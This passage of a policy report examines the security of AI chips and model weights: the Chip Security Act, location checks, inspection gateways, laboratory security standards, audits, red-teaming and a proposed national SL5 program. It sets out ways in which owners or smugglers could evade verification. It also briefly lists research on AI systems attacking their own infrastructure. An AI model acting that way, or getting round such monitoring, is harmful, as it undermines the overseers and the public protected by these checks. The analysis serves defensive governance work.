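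The signature identifies the chip, but the customer could still falsify the delay its server measures. The check would be stronger if the government's own reference server measured the delay. The requirement also applies only to companies that buy as neoclouds, and a smuggler who buys through a shell company has no reason to install anything.

#### The Chip Security Act

US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make exporters of advanced AI chips verify where the chips end up. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. In early December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval its sponsors needed to attach it to the annual defense bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act was not yet law and its final text had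 not appeared, but Eastland's unnamed sources said the text had changed little.

The committee's version calls for a "chip security mechanism", which can be software, hardware or regular visits by auditors, as the Commerce Department chooses. It doesn't require chips to report their location. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found timed signals to be the cheapest option. MIT Technology Review also considered timed signals the hardest to evade.

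Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's text and finds two weaknesses in the act. The audits are "periodic", so a company might know when to expect them and move chips back in time. The deadlines are also long, with the basic mechanism becoming compulsory a year after the act passes and better ones perhaps only after four. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the gateway also relies on surprise, because the owner learns what the inspector will examine only when it is too late to change it.

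### Does strong security make verification possible?

Security and verification share some requirements. An inspector can monitor a model whose weights exist at only three sites, each with a single outgoing link. A thief who steals the weights can run them at a site the inspector doesn't know about, and then even an honest report from the original owner no longer covers every use of the model. The gateway also depends on nothing leaving the site by another route, and an SL5 weight enclave comes closer to meeting that condition than an ordinary data center does.

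But the owner designed those protections for itself, and it can make exceptions. The SL5 standard lets large transfers leave on encrypted drives. A security officer would consider that a controlled procedure, but one drive can hold the whole model, so for an inspector it is a much larger gap than any leak through the gateway. Shielding that hides a rack's radio signals from spies also hides them from an inspector's sensors. An inspector who suspects the laboratory also has little reason to trust its own certification of the building.

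Security therefore makes verification easier only if the inspector can examine the barriers as well as the owner's paperwork. It does not help verify how models are used if their weights are already public.

### Does verification weaken security?

However, each inspection could give attackers another way in. The gateway handles decrypted traffic, so an attacker who took it over could read customers' conversations. The sealed room receives real data and may need the declared weights to replay it. Inspectors from a rival state would enter buildings that a laboratory's own researchers can enter only with an escort.

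Cankaya argues that a corrupted tap would still have to send out any secrets it collects. Its only line carries hashes, the owner receives a copy of everything on that line, and the owner's equipment re-sends the signal. This is a good defense against bulk theft but a weaker one against people, since a foreign inspector could bribe a technician or leave a device behind. The draft suggests using teams of people from diverse backgrounds who watch one another, which resembles the SL5 rule that two people must always be present.

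The risk depends mostly on what the added device can do. A location check needs the chip to sign a random number. A device that can only emit hashes could leak information but can't send commands. Remote control is riskier, because anyone who stole the control keys could stop every chip that accepts them.

Representative Bill Foster plans a bill for 2027 that would require advanced processors to have a license to operate and to confirm it before connecting. His proposal would do more against smugglers than the Chip Security Act, which would only show where a chip is. But it would also give hostile intelligence services a single target that they could use to shut down clusters around the world. Baseboard management controllers, which also accept remote commands, have a poor security record. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This would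 make a stolen key less useful, but it would also let a party block enforcement against itself.

### The objections of vendors, China and users

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Foster, NVIDIA's representatives told him in technical talks, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, 2026, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*). NVIDIA put none of this in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. It has since required a tool that tracks location, which makes "infeasible" hard to defend. "Untested" is fairer, because no one has shown that such checks withstand a well-funded smuggler.

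NVIDIA has also described diversion as very small compared with the computing power China already has. Public cases can't establish the total amount diverted, but they include the arrest of one defendant in October 2026 over servers worth more than $300 million.

Chinese officials have warned NVIDIA against tracking features and possible backdoors, according to Vietnam Star. NVIDIA says its GPUs have no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors, PC Guide reports. Software experts also told Reuters that a chip can prove its location without becoming less secure (The Decoder). Both replies concern the current product, but NVIDIA signs the firmware, so a Chinese buyer can reasonably fear that a later law will make it add a kill switch. Publishing the customer's software code doesn't address that fear, which is about the chip. A check that only Washington controls might enforce export rules,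 but China is unlikely to accept it as the basis for a treaty, and this is the best argument for gateways that both sides can inspect.

The civil-liberties objection applies most strongly to the gateway. To answer later challenges, a company would have to keep its customers' conversations for as long as the agreement required, and software in the sealed room would search some of them for forbidden uses. Only the result would leave the room. But because the software can be reprogrammed and the old conversations are kept, a government could ask to have them searched for signs of dissent too.

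Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power, and they warn that better lie detectors for staff interviews could be abused. Their main safeguards are confidential methods and a scope limited to very large clusters. The size limit protects people who run their own small models, but not the customers of a large AI company, whose conversations are on the clusters that inspectors would watch. An agreement that covered only training would avoid most of this problem but leave the use of finished models unchecked.

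## Setting standards, auditing clusters and dividing the work with government

Inspections between rival states are still only proposals. A government can act sooner at home by setting security standards for laboratories' clusters and checking that the laboratories meet them.

### Why a laboratory may spend too little

Suppose that better security would cost a laboratory $300 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a theft from 10% to 5%. If a theft would cost the company $2 billion, the security is worth only

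0.05 × $2 billion = $100 million

a year to the company, so it won't pay for it. If the theft would also do $20 billion of harm to other people, the same measures are worth $1.1 billion a year to society. These figures are invented, but the gap is plausible because a company whose weights are stolen still has its own copy and can go on selling access to it. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants backdoors in a model for use in a war. The company's profits don't suffer in peacetime.

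Competition makes the problem worse, because a laboratory that slows its research to improve security falls behind rivals that don't. The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025) argues that common requirements reduce this disincentive, because each company can trust that its competitors bear the same burden. That works only among the companies a rule covers, so an American rule would not slow down a Chinese laboratory.

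The argument for leaving companies alone is fairly convincing for ordinary criminals, because companies already have good reason to protect a product worth billions, and have the money and engineers to do it. It is much less convincing for states, because protection against them costs the most and much of the harm falls on the public. RAND judged in 2024 that if AI advanced quickly, adequate security would take investments well beyond what the industry seemed likely to make.

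### Laws and company promises

The European Union's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure. Its code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that sign it must name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, but they largely decide for themselves which other attackers to expect.

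California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights, but it sets no minimum standard for that protection. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about as much value as a $3 billion cluster with a four-year life loses every 12 hours.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) described a requirement that companies tell the US government how they protected their training runs and weights. The requirement came from an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

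Mitch and colleagues found that the security commitments of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on different standards and used different thresholds for deciding when a model needs more protection. According to Nevo, Google DeepMind's 2025 plan called for only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI committed to no specific security measures for comparably dangerous models. SL2 does not cover insiders or state attackers. Anthropic's standard for more dangerous models went further but still excluded state attackers. Companies can also change these policies whenever they like.

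### A standard still being written

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. The main result so far is NIST SP 800-239, the draft by Guo and Tomlinson that divides a data center into four zones. NIST published it in July 2026 and took comments until September 25. Its recommendations fall into six groups:

- protect the access zone, and log queries and answers to detect distillation
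- monitor how people and programs use data and models, and keep records that auditors can check
- trust no user or device by default, and use hardware roots of trust and confidential computing
- require a person's approval for critical actions, such as putting a new model into service
- design training jobs to survive hardware failures
- build security and compliance checks into the site from the start

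This is sensible advice, but nobody could use it to pass or fail a cluster. Guo and Tomlinson write that some high-security sites can limit the rate of outgoing data, for example, but they give no rate. They also call for automatic logging wherever data is handled, without slowing the computation, which they acknowledge is hard. They present the draft as groundwork for later guidelines, so these gaps are not really failures, but a laboratory ordering hardware in 2026 can't wait for NIST to specify what to buy.

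A parallel effort is meant to cover what the draft leaves out, such as buildings, suppliers and staff. Those subjects were on the agenda of a July 2026 workshop that NIST ran with the US military's high-performance computing program. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* describes the workshop as part of the agency's work on standards.

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), reviews the most widely used standards, including NIST's catalogs and the international standard ISO 27001, and concludes that none was designed for AI training. They assume that a defender can inspect traffic at certain points in the network, but accelerator networks have no such points. The standards also don't adequately protect checkpoints, which a company may treat as routine backups even though each one is a portable copy of the model.

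FAI recommends adapting an existing standard instead of writing a new one. A laboratory would start with NIST's controls for high-impact systems and record where its cluster needs something different. Thiergart and colleagues took the same approach in the SL5 draft. Meanwhile, the laboratory should put BMCs and other management equipment in its most protected tier, restrict access to checkpoint storage, and write response plans for events such as a poisoned checkpoint.

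Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 measures in RAND's benchmarks for SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of standards and guidance. They found no detailed standard to adapt for several of the measures, including confidential computing and the requirement for four independent layers of security. Existing standards don't cover egress limits either, so two laboratories could both claim SL4 with limits that differ a thousandfold.

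Mitch and colleagues want NIST to fill these gaps with industry's help, but its consultations are slow compared with the pace of AI development. NIST has begun a pilot project to publish rough early drafts. Moving faster could lock in a method before anyone knows whether it is the best one. For egress limits, a standard way to test the limit would probably stay useful longer than a standard number.

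### What made other industries comply

Mitch and colleagues also studied how the United States enforces security rules in other industries, including nuclear power, chemicals, electricity and health care. The clearest lesson is that self-reporting is not enough. Under HIPAA, the law that protects patients' records, the health department at first relied mainly on self-assessments. When it began auditing a sample of organizations, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department also relied on contractors to vouch for their own cybersecurity. In 2019 its auditors found that some did not use multifactor authentication, and many contractors now need an independent assessment.

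Regulators also need enough staff. HIPAA covers more than a million organizations, and at one point the health department had only 60 investigators, or about one for every 17,000. AI companies should be much easier to cover, because Belfield expects frontier regulation to concern only five to ten of them. With 60 investigators, a regulator could assign at least six to each company. Recruiting them would be difficult, because they would need to understand accelerator clusters and be willing to work for a government salary.

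A regulator must also be able to impose consequences. The electricity industry had voluntary reliability standards for decades, and some companies didn't fully follow them. Congress made such standards enforceable after the 2003 blackout, the largest in the grid's history. Nuclear regulators can suspend or revoke a plant's license, and they direct inspections toward plants with repeated or serious problems. Such powers can lapse, as they did when the chemical program's legal authority expired in 2023. The government has been unable to enforce the program's rules since.

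Keeping the rules up to date matters more than their form. The chemical program set 18 goals, such as deterring theft, and let each site choose how to meet them. This flexibility suited very different sites, but the government did not revise its cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade. The payment card industry wrote detailed rules, but some of the scanning tools it used to check compliance missed known flaws, so merchants with serious weaknesses received certificates.

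Little public data exists on how secure the companies in these programs were, so the study is good evidence of what makes companies follow rules but weaker evidence of what keeps attackers out. These industries also have no exact equivalent of model weights. A laboratory may never notice that someone has copied its weights, whereas a stolen chemical is missing from the warehouse.

Mitch and colleagues sketch four ways to apply these lessons to AI:

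| Approach | Why a laboratory would comply | Security they expect | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory federal standards | Fines and suspended operations | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Access to government contracts | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Reputation | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Its own interest | Low | Low |

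Only the first approach would apply to a laboratory that doesn't want to take part, but Congress would have to pass it, while the second needs only a change in purchasing rules. Belfield suggests letting only companies that accept oversight accumulate the newest chips. This is a stronger incentive than any in the table, because a company can pay a fine but can't train a frontier model without chips. It would also let a government decide which companies may compete.

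### How an audit would go

The mandatory version would sort laboratories by the amount of computing they use for training. As an illustration, Mitch and colleagues put the highest tier above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of capacity, would reach this threshold in 29 days. The amount of computing is only a rough guide to danger, but a regulator can know it before training starts, while a model's abilities often become clear only afterward.

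A top-tier laboratory would register its model, assess its own weaknesses and submit a security plan. Auditors would then compare the plan with what happens on site. The baseline would be roughly SL3, with further goals for stopping state-level attackers.

The first dispute would probably be over the audit's scope. A laboratory would like to show auditors its best cluster, but the weights may also be on a rented server, in a test system or in an old checkpoint. An attacker will look for the least protected copy, so the audit has to cover every system that holds the weights and every system that can control one of them, including the management zone and the machines that sign code. The laboratory should list these systems, and the auditors should search for copies of the weights that the list omits.

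The auditors would visit the site, question both executives and engineers, and ask staff to demonstrate procedures such as replacing a failed server. They should choose their own samples. If 5% of a cluster's servers run unapproved firmware, checking 60 servers at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. This check takes a few days and is good at revealing careless practice, but poor at finding a small number of targeted implants.

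Next, a red team would try to steal the weights. Mitch and colleagues suggest testers from the NSA or CISA, which already offer such tests free to defense contractors. A successful attack would show the laboratory what to fix, while a failed one would be evidence of security only against attackers with similar skill and time. A failed two-week attempt by three consultants, for example, would be weak evidence that a cluster meets SL3, which requires stopping larger teams working for months. Nobody can fully rehearse the kind of operation that SL5 is meant to stop, so auditors at that level have to rely more on the design of the barriers and on tests of each one.

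The cluster will change before the auditors finish their report. With annual audits, a serious fault that appeared at a random time would go unexamined for six months on average. Quarterly audits would cut that to about six weeks. Between audits, the laboratory would report serious incidents within 72 hours, submit regular network scans and send a quarterly summary of its risks. Employees could report violations confidentially.

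A laboratory that failed would get a deadline to fix the problem, for example 30 days for a critical flaw and 90 for a moderate one. Fines in the illustrative scheme start at $100,000 for lapses such as late incident reports, a trivial sum for a company with a $3 billion cluster. The highest fines begin at $10 million and add $5 million for each day the problem continues. Since leaving that cluster idle costs about $2 million a day, a laboratory facing the daily fine would save money by stopping work until it had fixed the problem. However, the scheme caps total fines at a share of annual revenue, such as 2%. A company with revenue of $20 billion would reach the cap after 78 days, and from then on only suspension would put pressure on it.

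Audits have two weaknesses that better procedures would only partly fix. First, if the laboratory chooses and pays the auditor, an auditor who gives clients failing results will lose business. Second, the full findings show attackers how to break in, so the auditors' computers become a target for the same intelligence services, and a regulator that publishes too much helps them. Publishing only the result, the date and the class of attacker that the test imitated would let customers judge a laboratory without revealing where it is vulnerable.

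### What only a state can supply

Companies cannot provide some defenses themselves, however much they spend. For example, an intelligence service may learn from its own spying that a foreign agency is targeting a particular laboratory. Its warning is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Experts interviewed by Mitch and colleagues complained that government information is often irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that companies have to deal with too many agencies. The study recommends one main contact in government and security clearances for some laboratory staff. Where clearances are impractical, agencies could issue warnings that omit how they got the information. The study also recommends first asking laboratories what they need, because more reports can bury the important ones.

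Staff vetting also depends on records that only a government can search. The US government already screens transportation workers, and Nevo points to nuclear power as a precedent for the legal changes that AI might need. Vetting would help guard against planted employees, but it would be a heavy burden in a field that recruits worldwide. Limiting it to people who can access the weights or change the barriers around them would exempt most researchers.

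Governments also have to defend the site itself from attacks like the strikes on data centers in the Gulf. A company can harden its buildings and keep spare capacity elsewhere, but it can't run air defenses.

Deterrence means persuading a state not to attack by convincing it that its victim will identify it and respond, and that the response will harm it more than the attack would benefit it. Missile strikes are easier to deter than theft because they are public and governments have well-understood ways of answering them. A skilled theft may go unnoticed, and spies from every major power steal secrets without starting a war, so a threat of severe retaliation might not be credible. Retaliation also would not recover the stolen weights. Deterrence can therefore supplement the barriers against theft but not replace them. It may be more effective against sabotage, particularly if a government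 says in advance that it would treat corrupting a model its military uses as an attack on the military.

### What the experts would do first

Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 people from industry, government and civil society where progress would most improve AI security. They held structured interviews, refined the answers in a workshop and ranked the results twice, once by importance and once by value for money. The first six in each ranking were:

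| Rank | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage | A public collection of trusted security tools and guidance |
| 2 | Sharing information about threats and incidents | Specifications for top-tier red-teaming |
| 3 | Rules for what AI agents may access | Plans for responding to incidents |
| 4 | Confidential computing | Managing the risks of AI agents |
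| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Studying how AI systems might attack their own infrastructure |
| 6 | Public-private partnerships | Sharing information about threats and incidents |

Auditing methods ranked seventh for importance and the secure weight module eighth. Information sharing is the only item in the top six of both lists, so it is a good place to start. Deterrence is first on the first list but is not in the top six of the second, perhaps because experts agree that it matters but don't see a cheap way to achieve it.

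Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming and audits to AI laboratories and governments, and two of them are cofounders with equity in it. Irregular also helped design the interviews and the workshop. The paper discloses all this and says that Irregular could profit if others adopt the paper's recommendations. Independent reviewers knew of the conflict when they checked the work. Specifications for red-teaming may well belong in second place, but that result deserves less weight than the first-place ranking of deterrence, which Irregular can't sell.

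The literature also comes from a small group of people. Sella Nevo led RAND's 2024 report on model weights, wrote the proposal for a national sprint to SL5, is a senior author of this agenda and advised Mitch and colleagues on their study. All four works conclude that laboratories need much better security and more help from government, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if four unconnected groups had reached it.

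### Clusters abroad

Laboratories that can't get enough electricity at home may build data centers in another country. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may increasingly target data centers to harm a rival. An adversary may be more willing to attack an American company's site in a third country than one in the United States, because it could expect a milder response. The company would also depend on the host country's air defenses.

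The host government may be the larger problem, because it controls the local police, power supply and courts, and can order local staff to cooperate and keep quiet about it. Its intelligence service might have months of access to the building before the first server arrives. Guards have to make up for the limits of confidential computing, and abroad they may answer to the state the laboratory is worried about. A friendly government can also change during the hardware's four-year life.

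A laboratory could still use clusters abroad to serve older or less capable models, whose theft would matter less, while training its best models at home. If it kept the decryption keys at home, it could refuse to restart a foreign site it no longer trusted, but it could not recover weights already copied from memory. Belfield goes further and proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together at heavily protected facilities. Shared ownership would give the host a stake in security, but each additional partner would increase the risk of espionage and add more officials and political interests to deal with.

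### A national sprint to SL5

Nevo's sprint would combine these government tasks. The White House would coordinate the Defense, Commerce and Energy Departments, the intelligence agencies and others for two to three years. They would fund tamper-resistant hardware and easier formal verification, develop vetting for laboratory staff, and map the supply chain down to individual components. Every quarter, teams from the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems in ways commercial testers can't imitate, using undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' passwords.

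The most expensive part is a secure data center. Agencies would first study whether one is feasible, then build small pilots that run finished models, and finally full-scale sites. The government would own these sites and operate them with private partners, as it does with its national laboratories. Nevo expects construction to cost tens of billions of dollars.

Nevo wants the country to start developing SL5 now as an option, not a requirement. The hardware and buildings take years, so a government can't buy this protection in an emergency. Developing the tools would not by itself slow research, and a pilot site could protect a model whose importance became clear only after training.

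The obvious objection is that the sites would cost $30 billion, as much as ten $3 billion clusters, and nobody has shown that they would stop a top-priority operation. The staged plan addresses much of this objection because the feasibility study and pilots would cost far less and could end the project early. A secure site should do useful work from the beginning rather than hold chips in reserve, because a $3 billion reserve cluster would lose about $750 million of its value every year.

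The promise not to slow research may not hold. Once SL5 exists, officials will be tempted to require it, and the current draft standard would ban interactive coding near the weights and require escorts for most researchers. Such rules would burden small companies most. Mitch and colleagues report that firms with fewer than 50 employees already find the security rules for defense contractors a serious barrier.

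Secrecy would also keep outside researchers from finding flaws in AI systems and chip security, as they do now. An employee who believes a model is dangerous can call a journalist today, but she might risk prison for doing so if she held a clearance. Any program of this kind needs a lawful way for staff to report danger to someone outside their chain of command, such as a legislative committee with cleared members.

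More money would not resolve the objection that the proposal could concentrate power. It would put very capable models in a few government-owned buildings that only vetted people may enter. Those protections would keep out foreign spies, but they would also make it easier for a small group of officials or executives to use the models without anyone else knowing. Requiring two people to approve an operation doesn't help if both answer to the same person. Belfield argues that a joint project with allies would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than one run by a single state or company. That could help, provided the allies could see what the models were being used for and had the power to stop it.

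Some parts of the sprint raise these objections much more than others. Hardware research, shared threat intelligence and tests by skilled attackers would improve security at any laboratory and concentrate little new power, so governments could begin them immediately. Before paying for full-scale sites, a legislature should decide who may run a model there, who may see the logs, and who may shut the model down.
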